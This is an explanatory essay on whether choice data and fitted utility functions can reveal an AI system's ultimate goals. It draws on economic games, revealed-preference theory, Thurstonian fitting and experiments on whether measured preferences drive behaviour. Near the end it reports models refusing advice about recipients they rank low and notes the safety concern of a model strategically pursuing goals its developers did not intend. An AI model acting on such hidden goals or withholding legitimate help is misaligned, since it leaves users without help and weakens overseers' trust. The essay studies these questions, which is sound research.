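# Whether behavioural profiles can reveal the ultimate goals of AI systems

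## What behavioural profiles and ultimate goals are

A behavioural profile summarises what a system chooses across many situations, for example as a ranking of options or a table of how often it picks each one. An ultimate goal is a state of affairs that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. People may read an AI system's profile as a description of its ultimate goals, so it matters whether that reading is sound.

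Suppose someone asks a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, to divide $100 between itself and a stranger. It offers the stranger $50, and when the request is repeated, it offers $50 or close to it nearly every time. Economists call this set-up the dictator game. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) explains that a player who cared only about money would give nothing, because the stranger cannot retaliate against a mean offer. Economists therefore commonly treat the amount given as a measure of concern for others.

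Real results come close to this example. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose parameters anyone can download, play a $100 version of the game. It gave the other player 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% in the earlier experiments with people that they cite. The average also changed easily with the prompt (the text that the model receives). It was 49.1% when the prompt opened by calling the model a "generous" decision maker, and 22.1% when "selfish" replaced "generous".

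### What a profile contains

A series of $50 offers is a thin profile, and a fuller one records how the offers change with the situation. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports offers from ten downloadable models under different pot sizes, different roles assigned by the prompt, and prompts that did or did not require a reason. In this version of the game, the recipient can refuse, but the divider then keeps the whole pot, so refusal is no threat. The size of the pot hardly affected the share offered, while the role had a very large effect on some models and almost none on others. The table shows the share offered when the prompt asked for no reason, calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

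| Model | Advises the player | Plays, in a first-person prompt | Takes the role of "Player A" in a third-person prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

"This model splits evenly" therefore describes OLMo 2 fairly well but not Mistral Small 3.1, whose offer depends on how the prompt describes the same game. A profile can also cover other games. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compares four models with human players in several games, including the ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if the recipient refuses the offer. As the recipient, GPT accepted as little as $1 in all 100 simulations. Profiles can be condensed too, as when Cook and colleagues reduce each model's offers to a few fitted numbers,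 including one for its aversion to keeping more than the other player gets.

Even a full behavioural profile doesn't establish why a model chooses as it does. Cook and colleagues collected models' explanations for their offers in a game where the divider loses nothing if an offer is refused. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified an offer of 40% partly on the ground that offers of about that size are "commonly accepted". Gemma 3 justified offering next to nothing with "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing". Neither explanation fits that game. Both seem to be borrowed from the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, yet the two models made opposite choices. In the ultimatum game itself, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) report in *How does AI Distribute the pie?* that a distinct "altruistic" pattern of offers actually reflected the risk of rejection, so a selfish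 but careful player might make the same offers.

So the model might give the $50 for the stranger's benefit, or as a way of getting something else. It might also be following a norm of equal division. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* explains human giving this way. On its account, people feel bad when they fall short of the norm, and those more inclined to follow rules feel worse. As Zhang and colleagues point out, prosocial behaviour alone does not reveal what generates it.

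### Ends, means and by-products

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives a standard account of what makes a goal ultimate. It uses a simple picture of practical reasoning, in which a desire and a belief together cause a further desire. For example, someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street comes to want to go there. That desire may combine with another belief, such as that the number 12 bus stops there, to produce a desire to catch the bus. Desires that arise or persist because of such reasoning are instrumental. An agent's desires cannot all be instrumental, because the chain would then run in a circle or go back forever. The agent must therefore want at least one thing for its own sake, rather than because getting it would help to satisfy another desire. A desire of this kind is ultimate.

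On this picture, several combinations of desire and belief could lead to the $50 offer. A desire that the stranger be better off, plus a belief that money will achieve this, produces a desire to offer $50. So does a desire for the user's approval, plus a belief that users approve of even splits. In either case, the profile includes only the offer.

The social psychologist C. Daniel Batson used this distinction in a long series of experiments on whether people ever help others for the others' sake. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) defines altruism as a motivational state whose ultimate goal is to increase another's welfare, and egoism as one whose ultimate goal is to increase one's own. *Four Motives for Community Involvement* (Batson, Ahmad and Tsang, 2002) points out that "ultimate" does not mean "cosmic" or "most important", and gives having bike paths to ride on as an example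 of an ultimate goal. A person can have several ultimate goals at once, some of them weak, and can pursue an instrumental goal with great energy.

Batson also distinguishes goals from what he calls unintended consequences, the by-products of pursuing a goal. Helping someone usually relieves that person and also makes the helper feel better. On the egoistic account, feeling better is the ultimate goal and the other person's relief is the means to it. On the altruistic account, the other person's relief is the ultimate goal and feeling better is an unintended consequence. The outcomes are the same on both accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* retell a story about Thomas Hobbes, who explained his alms to a beggar by saying that they relieved the man's distress and also his own distress at seeing it. Hobbes may well have described both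 effects correctly, but his explanation doesn't settle which one was his ultimate goal.

Pleasure can follow from reaching a goal without being the goal. Batson and Shaw make this point in reply to an old argument for egoism, which holds that people are always pleased to get what they aim at, so pleasure must be their aim. They say this confuses two claims. Reaching a goal may always bring pleasure, but that is compatible with altruism. The claim that pleasure is always the goal restates egoism and needs its own evidence. The same reasoning applies to the language model. An even split leaves the stranger with $50, probably pleases the user and conforms to a common norm, and a system that aimed at any one of these would also bring about the other two.

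It might also aim at none of them. Batson and Shaw confine altruism and egoism to goal-directed activity, so a reflex is neither, even if it benefits someone. The counterpart in a language model would be a learned rule, which is a trained disposition to respond in a certain way to a type of situation without aiming at any further outcome. For example, a model might produce an equal division whenever a prompt resembles a sharing problem, and the rule would fully explain why it did so.

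### The word "proximate"

Some writers loosely call an instrumental goal a "proximate" motive, in contrast to an ultimate one. This can be confusing, because biologists use the same two words for a different distinction, which *The Exercise–Affect–Adherence Pathway* attributes to Ernst Mayr. In biology, proximate causes are the biological or psychological mechanisms that control a behaviour here and now (the how), while ultimate causes concern the behaviour's evolutionary function (the why).

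When a parent feeds a child out of concern for the child, the child's welfare is an ultimate goal in Batson's terms. In Mayr's terms, the concern is a proximate cause, because it is part of the psychological mechanism behind the behaviour, and the ultimate cause is that such concern helped the parent's ancestors leave descendants. All motives are proximate causes in Mayr's sense, including selfless ones. The evolutionary benefit does not make the parent's motive selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson with the point that natural selection could well have given organisms an ultimate desire for their offspring's welfare because acting on it raised the parents' own fitness.

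Biologists disagree about what "ultimate causation" means. *More on how and why* reports that one pair of commentators on an earlier article took it to mean function, while another took it to mean evolutionary history. "Instrumental" is the safer word for a means.

### Training, reward and policy

The biological distinction does have a rough counterpart in AI, because training, like evolution, explains where a disposition came from.

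Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This is repeated over an enormous amount of text (up to 5 trillion tokens for OLMo 2), including writing about economics. Cook and colleagues found that recent models drew on published results about the games they were playing.

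In the second stage, developers use rewards to adjust the model. The scores for its replies may come from human judges, a second model that imitates those judges, or a program that checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. The rule that assigns the scores is called the reward function, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. If judges prefer fair and polite replies, the trained model will tend to produce them. Cook and colleagues note that developers deliberately instil some tendencies this way, while others come unintentionally from the original text.

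Training produces a policy, which is a full mapping from situations to actions. A language model's policy maps every possible prompt to the probabilities of the possible replies. A behavioural profile covers a small sample of that policy.

A model trained this way need not have reward as its ultimate goal. The score changes the parameters during training, but nothing in the procedure requires the finished model to represent the score or aim at it, just as the parent need not aim at leaving descendants. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, consider a similar case in humans, that of people who have acquired an ultimate desire for others' well-being because having it brought them rewards. They see a taint of egoism in the desire's origin and call the altruism "non-classical", but they still count it as altruism.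 On the standard account, this history of reward matters even less, and whether the desire is ultimate depends on whether it arises from, or now rests on, a belief that satisfying it will bring something else.

### Why the ultimate goal matters

The difference matters partly because it affects prediction. As long as giving serves both goals, a model that gives to help and a model that gives to please will make the same offers, and the profile will predict both equally well. Prediction becomes harder when giving stops serving one of those goals. Batson and colleagues describe a business executive who supports the bike paths to improve his or her public image, and who will probably lose interest once there is an easier way to improve it. They also describe a student who volunteers at a nursing home to put it on her résumé. She achieves that goal on her first visit, so she is unlikely to keep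 volunteering.

Suppose the user says he admires hard bargainers. If the $50 was a means to his approval, the offer should drop. If the stranger's welfare was the ultimate goal, the remark gives no reason to offer less. If the $50 came from a learned rule, the offer depends on whether the new prompt still resembles the prompts that trigger the rule. A developer who had seen only the original profile would have no basis for choosing between these forecasts, and developers most need forecasts for new situations.

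Knowing the goal does not make behaviour easy to predict, though. Batson and colleagues say that what a person does also depends on the strength of the motive, the person's other motives and the options available. A weak ultimate goal of helping strangers might never show up in an allocation.

The other reason concerns the system's own welfare. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) starts from a common definition of welfare as what is non-instrumentally good for someone. Some theories tie this to getting what one wants, and the more plausible versions count only what one wants for its own sake. The person who reaches the bar on Main Street and finds it closed has satisfied the desire to go there but is no better off. If a theory of this kind applied to language models, things would go badly for the model whenever the money failed to arrive if its ultimate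 goal were the stranger's gain, but not if its ultimate goal were approval and the user was still pleased. Even a stable instrumental preference would show at most what tends to lead to the system's good.

Whether current systems have goals or welfare is in dispute. Tagliabue and Dung cite Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini as arguing that some current systems have welfare. They also cite other philosophers who expect near-future systems to have it, and several sceptics. They take no position and ask only how one would measure welfare if the models were capable of it. Cook and colleagues write that language models "don't actually want anything: they aren't sentient", and use "preferences" to mean regularities in choice. Batson and Shaw were not writing about machines, but they thought that setting and seeking goals needs high-level processes like those found in higher mammals,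 and their definition refers to an organism that *experiences* a force towards its goal. Anyone who holds that language models experience nothing could refuse to apply this definition to them.

That refusal would seriously weaken the welfare reason, but it would weaken the predictive one much less. Batson and Shaw's definition also includes behaviour, in that an agent with a goal tries another route when something blocks the first and stops when it reaches the goal. A system could behave this way whether or not it feels anything. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any fact about its goals beyond such behaviour.

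## Fitting a utility function to an AI system's choices

Judging a model's goals first requires an orderly description of its choices. A common one is a utility function, which assigns a number to each option so that the model chooses as if it were picking the option with the highest number. Economists developed the method to describe consumers' choices, and researchers now apply it to language models.

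### From choices to preferences

Older economic theory started from a preference, such as one for whatever gives more pleasure, and derived choices from it. As Osmani explains in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, revealed-preference theory instead takes choice as basic and treats the preference ordering as a formal description of choices, without reference to motives (a disregard that Sen criticised). Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, credits revealed preference to the economist Paul Samuelson. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the bundle she bought, without anyone having to ask her.

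It takes at least two choices to show an inconsistency. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that an agent who chose x when y was available does not choose y on another occasion when x is available. This rules out direct reversals but not longer cycles, in which the agent chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) covers those as well.

When choices are made under a budget, a chosen bundle is directly revealed preferred to every bundle that would have cost no more at the same prices, and strictly so to every bundle that would have cost less. If x is revealed preferred to y and y to z, then x is also revealed preferred to z. Choices violate GARP if x is revealed preferred to z, directly or through a chain of such comparisons, while z is directly and strictly revealed preferred to x.

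In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if there is a well-behaved utility function under which every chosen bundle has the highest utility its budget allowed. "Well-behaved" means that the function rises when there is more of everything, has no jumps, and gives a mixture of two bundles at least the average of their utilities.

### Two budgets, worked through

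Suppose a model has 60 tokens to spend on dollars for itself and dollars for a stranger. Under budget 1, a dollar for itself costs 1 token and a dollar for the stranger costs 2. Budget 2 reverses these prices. The table shows two possible records, with the model's own dollars first in each pair.

| Record | Choice under budget 1 | Choice under budget 2 | Cost of the budget 2 choice under budget 1 | Cost of the budget 1 choice under budget 2 |
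|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes GARP | ($12, $24) | ($10, $40) | 90 tokens | 48 tokens |
| Fails GARP | ($10, $25) | ($25, $10) | 45 tokens | 45 tokens |

In the passing record, the model chose ($10, $40) under budget 2 when it could have had ($12, $24) with 12 tokens to spare, which reveals a strict preference for ($10, $40). Its choice under budget 1 doesn't contradict this, because ($10, $40) was outside that budget. In the failing record, each time the model chose one bundle, it could have had the other with 15 tokens to spare. These choices reveal a strict preference for each bundle over the other, so no utility function of the required kind fits them.

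Afriat's work also supplies a recipe for building the function. It requires a utility level U for each chosen bundle and a positive weight λ for each budget, such that for any two budgets i and j:

U(j) ≤ U(i) + λ(i) × (cost of bundle j under budget i − cost of bundle i under budget i)

With both weights set to 1, the passing record gives U(2) ≤ U(1) + 30 and U(1) ≤ U(2) − 12. Setting U(1) = 0 and U(2) = 20 satisfies both. If m stands for the model's dollars and s for the stranger's, the resulting function is:

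u(m, s) = the smaller of (m + 2s − 60) and (2m + s − 40)

Under budget 1, m + 2s cannot exceed 60, so no affordable bundle scores above 0, and ($12, $24) scores 0. Under budget 2, no affordable bundle scores above 20, and ($10, $40) scores 20. In the failing record, the same recipe would require each bundle to have lower utility than the other, whatever the weights, which is impossible.

A record can also pass because its choices reveal too little to contradict each other. Had the model chosen ($40, $10) under budget 1 and ($10, $40) under budget 2, each bundle would have cost 90 tokens under the other budget, so neither choice would have revealed a preference between the two bundles. A serious test therefore needs many budgets that overlap.

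### Moral choices under budgets

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) built such a test for moral opinions and gave it to 39 models in October 2024. The models rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm and that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent for a large social benefit. Each model answered without restrictions in the first round, then went through 160 rounds in which it had to pick from a menu of 100 complete sets of answers.

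Each menu worked like a budget, starting from one corner of the answer space, such as all zeros or all fives. Each step away from that corner used 2 units on one question and 1 unit on the others, and every set of answers on the menu used exactly 12 units. Combining the 32 corners with five sets of step values gave the 160 rounds.

A menu of 100 answers could easily leave out the ones a model would otherwise choose, so Seror did not require perfect consistency, and instead measured how far the budgets would have to shrink for a model's contradictions to disappear. The study compared the result with 1,000 simulated records of random picks from the same menus. Only seven of the 39 models were more consistent than at least 95% of their simulated records, and two of those beat 99%. If all 39 had answered at random, about two would have reached the 95% mark by luck, so some of the consistency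 is probably real. Even so, for the least consistent of the seven, the budgets had to shrink to a third of their size. Seror cautions that the limited menus lower these scores.

Some models clearly weren't weighing the options. Several chose "Option 1" throughout, and a Mistral model described one answer as "just a random selection as I don't have personal preferences". Seror also fitted an ideal answer to each question for the seven more consistent models, and most of these ideals fell near the middle of the scale. Llama 3.2 1B answered 0 to every statement when it was free to choose, yet its fitted ideals lay between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests it may have been censoring itself in the free round. But random picks from menus spread evenly around the scale would also average out near the middle, so these ideals may indicate weak preferences more than moderate ones.

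### When the same question gets different answers

GARP treats each choice as definite, but a language model may answer the same question differently on different attempts. A random-utility model allows for this by letting the utility of each option vary. In the Thurstonian version, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each option x has a bell curve of possible utilities with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The agent behaves as if it drew one number from each option's curve and picked the option with the larger number. If the draws are independent, the probability of choosing x over y is:

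P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Suppose receiving a horse has a mean utility of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while receiving a kayak has a mean utility of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference in means is 0.6, and the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is 1. The model should therefore choose the horse with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73% of the time.

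To fit the utilities, an algorithm adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed proportions. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) simplifies the formula by setting every standard deviation to 1. With the means above, the horse would then be chosen only 66% of the time, so the same gap between two utilities can predict different probabilities depending on the standard deviations. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) points out that a utility of zero does not mark indifference, because adding the same amount to every mean leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number also leaves them unchanged.

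Utilities can always be fitted to a language model's choice between two options, because some pair of utilities will reproduce any probabilities the model assigns to the answers "A" and "B". The model's architecture does not ensure the conditions for stable preferences, so *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats them as restrictions to test. One such condition is that two labels for the same option should receive equal probability. Another check is whether a single set of utilities can fit many pairs at once. With 500 options there are 124,750 possible pairs and only 1,000 numbers to fit (a mean and a standard deviation for each option), so the fit can be poor.

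### Coherence and scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used Thurstonian fitting to argue that language models have developed value systems. They assembled 500 short outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, repeated each prompt ten times. An algorithm chose which pairs to ask about next, favouring outcomes with similar fitted utilities and outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons so far.

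These answers are choices only in a limited sense, because a model that answers "A" does not receive a kayak. Mazeika and colleagues themselves class them mainly as stated preferences, which an agent reports when asked.

The main text reports results for 23 models, using scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, to compare their capability. More capable models gave more decisive answers and were more consistent when the order of the options changed. They also produced fewer of the preference cycles that GARP forbids. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas random answers would produce cycles in 25%. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' answers more accurately than smaller models' answers.

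Some of this coherence is unsurprising, because almost any large body of human writing reflects a preference for $500,000 over $10, and for a fall in poverty over an asteroid strike. A model that had learned these common preferences would answer consistently over much of the list. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another more closely, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. They still think the models are doing more than parroting opinions, because the utilities have structure that a collection of separate biases would lack.

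One part of that structure is the expected-utility property. A lottery's utility should equal the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of 0, then a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing should have a utility of 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to lotteries and to their prizes, and found that the gap between a lottery's fitted utility and this weighted average shrank as models became more capable. The same held when a model had to estimate the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly equal to the weighted average over the possible candidates.

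They also examined free-form answers to questions such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum if it could save only one. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in over 60% of such questions, compared with 36.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small model from the dictator-game experiment. How impressive these rates are depends on the number of options, since guessing would succeed half the time with two paintings and a tenth of the time with ten. The largest models' results suggest that the utilities carry over from forced choices to ordinary text. But in both formats the model only names an outcome, so separate tests are needed to find out whether fitted utilities affect how hard a model works for one.

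### Changing the answer format

The most widely discussed results in *Utility Engineering* concern human lives. Mazeika and colleagues elicited GPT-4o's utilities for saving different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

They calculated from these curves that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan. Because the curves are logarithmic, if two countries' curves have the same slope a, a rate of 10 to 1 means that nationality shifts utility by as much as saving ten people instead of one. If a model's answers depend only weakly on the number of people saved, a is small, so even a slight preference for one country produces a large exchange rate.

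*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that the forced choice may have produced the ranking. The researchers asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, using the same 11 countries as the original study. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. When they used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option in every comparison. They acknowledge that they averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their experiment only roughly reproduces the original finding.

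Other experiments by Khan and colleagues suggest that the problem is wider. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the answers or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than one standard deviation of the variation between countries in human answers. In a simulated hiring task, asking for reasons before the rating also changed which cover letters the models preferred. They conclude that models largely construct their answers in response to how a question is asked.

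Before this criticism, Mazeika and colleagues had already put the questions in seven languages, altered capitalisation and punctuation, reworded the request, relabelled the options, and embedded the questions in long software-engineering logs. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted utilities correlated strongly across the versions. This is good evidence against the idea that any small change scrambles the ranking. However, none of these variations offered a neutral answer, so they do not directly address the objection about countries.

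When Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. They infer that always answering "A" is a way of expressing indifference, which averaging over the two orders turns into a 50–50 split. This averaging improved the fit for a wide range of models. Forced choices can therefore register indifference. But GPT-4o's choices between countries did not average out to a tie, as they should have if it had been indifferent in this way.

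GPT-4o therefore favours some countries when it has to pick one, but reports no preference when that option is available. The neutral answer could be a trained courtesy that hides a real lean, or the lean could be an artefact of a question that gives an indifferent agent no way to express indifference. Revealed-preference theory offers no reason to trust one format over the other, because picking "No preference" is also a choice. The 10-to-1 rate is therefore best read as describing GPT-4o's forced choices, not its settled valuation of lives.

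### Tests in 2026

Researchers have continued to use the method on newer models, with mixed results for coherence. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested 16 models on "ladders", series of options arranged in tiers of intensity, to see whether their choices followed the order of the tiers. The tiers predicted choices on new data well, with an average score of 91.8%, where 100% is perfect prediction and 66.4% is the score expected with no real relationship. Yet most models did not rank the tiers in a fully consistent order. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did comparatively well, scoring 96.1% for prediction and 80.1% for consistency. This matters for the argument from scale because a utility function can predict most of a model's choices even when the model has no complete ordering for the function to represent.

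*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the Thurstonian procedure with between 136 and 168 outcomes in each subject area, and set aside 5% of the pairs to check the predictions. When a model gave no usable answer, the researchers counted half a vote for each option. This keeps refusals in the data but makes them look the same as indifference, so a model that declines to rank human lives would receive the same score as one that considers them equal.

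The fitted function can also change with the role a prompt assigns. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* fitted separate utilities to the same 6,000 tasks under six personas and under no persona. The correlation between any two of these seven sets of utilities was at most 0.51 in absolute value. This is compatible with the stability Mazeika and colleagues found across languages and labels, since a persona changes much more than the wording. But, as with the dictator-game offers, a claim about what "the model" prefers needs to specify the kind of prompt.

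### What "as if" allows

Even if none of these problems arose and a model's choices fitted a utility function perfectly, Afriat's theorem would show only that the model chooses *as if* it were maximising that function. It wouldn't follow that the model calculates the function. For example, a program could consist of a table with two entries, which returns ($12, $24) for budget 1 and ($10, $40) for budget 2. Its choices pass GARP, and the function u(m, s) worked out earlier describes them exactly, but the program never compares bundles or calculates anything like u.

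The same holds for Thurstonian fitting. The bell curves summarise how often a model picks each option, and a model can produce those proportions without drawing random utilities. Seror writes that consistent moral answers may come from surface imitation of moral discourse, and that the method does not identify their source. A lookup table is an unlikely explanation for a large model's coherence, because nobody could have stored answers to so many new pairs in advance. The coherence could still come from learned rules or absorbed opinions.

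Mazeika and colleagues needed evidence beyond models' choices to argue that models represent their utilities internally. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that take a model's internal activity as input, to predict the fitted mean and standard deviation of each outcome's utility. In larger models, these predictions were nearly as accurate as the ordinary fit. The internal activity of these models therefore contains information that predicts how they will rank an outcome. This is evidence of an internal representation, but it does not establish that the models use that information when they choose.

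Even if a system does represent and use a utility function, that function may not reveal its ultimate goals. If a program calculated u(m, s) and picked the option with the highest result, we still couldn't tell from the formula whether it valued the stranger's gain for its own sake or as a way to please users, because the formula would be the same in both cases. The $50 offer left the same question open.

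A fitted utility combines the value an outcome has for its own sake with the value of everything it is expected to bring about. If "You receive $500,000" has a fitted utility of 2, all of that might be intrinsic, or none of it. Money is the standard example of something people want for what it can buy, yet most people would rank it near the top of their lists. A high ranking is therefore poor evidence that an outcome is an ultimate goal.

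### The instrumentality test

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the fitted utilities of some states could be explained as means to others. They designed 20 scenarios, each with two starting states that lead to two end states with different probabilities. For example, one start might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other only 20% of the time. The researchers then looked for rewards on the end states alone that would account for the model's utilities for all four states. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad ending 0, the starting states should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. The "instrumentality loss" measures how far the model's utilities depart from the best-fitting pattern of this kind.

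The loss fell substantially as models became more capable, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models value some states as means to others. The test measures more than a ranking. In this example, the gap in utility between the starting states has to be half the gap between the endings, which a model could easily get wrong.

A model could also have an instrumentality loss of zero without reasoning from means to ends. Suppose the starting states are working hard and slacking off, and the endings are being promoted and being passed over. People generally speak well of hard work and even better of promotions. A model that had learned these attitudes separately might rate the four states at 0.7, 0.2, 1 and 0, in that order, without deriving any rating from another. These ratings would give a loss of zero, even though the model valued hard work for its own sake or had merely learned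 to speak well of it.

The control condition does not rule this out. Mazeika and colleagues replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that working hard made promotion less likely, and the loss was much higher. They take this as further evidence that models value certain outcomes as means to others. If they changed the probabilities only in their calculation, the result shows that the models' utilities fit the way the world usually works, but separately learned attitudes would fit it too. If the prompts told the models about the reversed probabilities, the result counts against the conclusion, because an agent that valued hard work only as a means to promotion would have rated hard work lower, and the loss would have stayed low.

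If a model rated hard work lower after coming to believe that hard work no longer leads to good outcomes, that would be direct evidence that it values hard work as a means. A good match between utilities and realistic probabilities is weaker evidence, because two sets of numbers can agree without one depending on the other.

The test is even further from identifying ultimate goals. A promotion counts as an end in these scenarios only because the scenarios stop there. If someone wanted the promotion for the salary, and the salary for a house, the calculation would still place all the reward on the promotion. Adding the salary as a further state would move the reward to the end of the longer scenario.

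## Checking whether a measured preference motivates other behaviour

A fitted ranking predicts which of two outcomes a model will name when asked. If the ranking also reflects something the model pursues, it should help predict the model's behaviour in other situations. One way to check is to promise the model a highly ranked outcome for good work on an unrelated task, promise it a low-ranked outcome for the same task in a second prompt, and compare the quality of the work.

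Expected-utility reasoning gives a rough idea of what to look for. Suppose that trying harder raises the chance of success by Δp, and that the model gives probability c to the promise being kept. Let V be the value it places on the outcome, compared with the outcome not happening. The expected gain from trying harder is then:

gain = c × Δp × V

Suppose an agent is promised an outcome if it succeeds at a task. If it thinks the promise has a 50% chance of being kept (c = 0.5) and extra effort raises its chance of success by 20 percentage points (Δp = 0.2), that effort is worth 1 when the outcome is worth 10, but only 0.2 when the outcome is worth 2. If the agent has some reason to avoid effort, it should work harder for the first outcome. The difference in effort disappears if the agent doesn't believe the promise, if effort can't improve the result, if the agent would do its best for either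 outcome, or if the measured preference plays no part in what the agent does. The preference lacks motivational force only in the last case, so a null result is hard to interpret without controls.

### Writing for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman ran this check on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. They first fitted each model's utilities in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving animals of different species, saving people from different countries, and political policies. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, ranked saving 60 humans at the top of the animal list and saving one cockroach near the bottom. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

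Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, and postmortems (reports on what went wrong in an incident), and translated passages from Chinese into English. The prompt presented the task as a competition and said that if the model's entry won, "the sponsor will fund the following intervention", followed by one of the outcomes. It added that the judges would not see this promise and that the entry should not mention it.

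For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once when promised an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once when promised one from the bottom third. Three other language models, which did not see the promises, compared the two pieces of work in both orders, and the majority decided which was better.

The promised outcome made no detectable difference. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie. Among the rest, the work done for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), compared with the 50% expected by chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The win rate did not rise reliably with the gap in utility, although it was highest, at 57.3%, in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps.

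### What the controls rule out

On its own, a result of 51.2% could mean that the judges could not recognise better work, that the models could not vary the quality of their writing, or that the models ignored the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman tested these possibilities with three more contrasts, using the same tasks and judging method.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | 95% interval |
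|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Direct request for effort against no request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

In the effort contrast, the promised outcome in both prompts was funding for treatment at a children's hospital, and one prompt ended with a request that the model do its very best. Adding the request reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could produce better writing and the judges could recognise it. The request also lengthened the postmortems by about 66 words on average, whereas a high-ranked outcome lengthened them by fewer than two.

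The role contrast shows that a single adjective can shift quality without any explicit request for effort. But neither of these contrasts changes the promised outcome, so they don't show whether the models respond to it. The models wrote worse when success would fund a harmful cause than when the prompt named no cause, so the sentence about the sponsor can affect the writing.

The contrast shows that the models process the promise, but not that they believe it or weigh the consequences. Zhou and Ackerman deliberately picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. They removed outright refusals, but the remaining text could still show a milder reluctance, which a learned rule that responds to harmful wording would produce.

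### Preferences that carry over to advice and choices

Other experiments have found more transfer, mostly where the second behaviour resembles the original question. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed leading models. They were interested in safety, because a model cannot strategically pursue a goal its developers did not intend unless its preferences affect what it does. They had each model choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, they asked which of two recipients a user should give to. The rankings from the models' choices and from their advice were almost identical, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

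The models gave advice that matched their preferences without being told to. However, "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, and a model could answer both from a single opinion about which recipient is more deserving. The refusals are somewhat stronger evidence that the preferences motivate other behaviour, because the model withholds help instead of restating an opinion. But training a model to be cautious about controversial organisations could both lower their ranking and cause the refusals.

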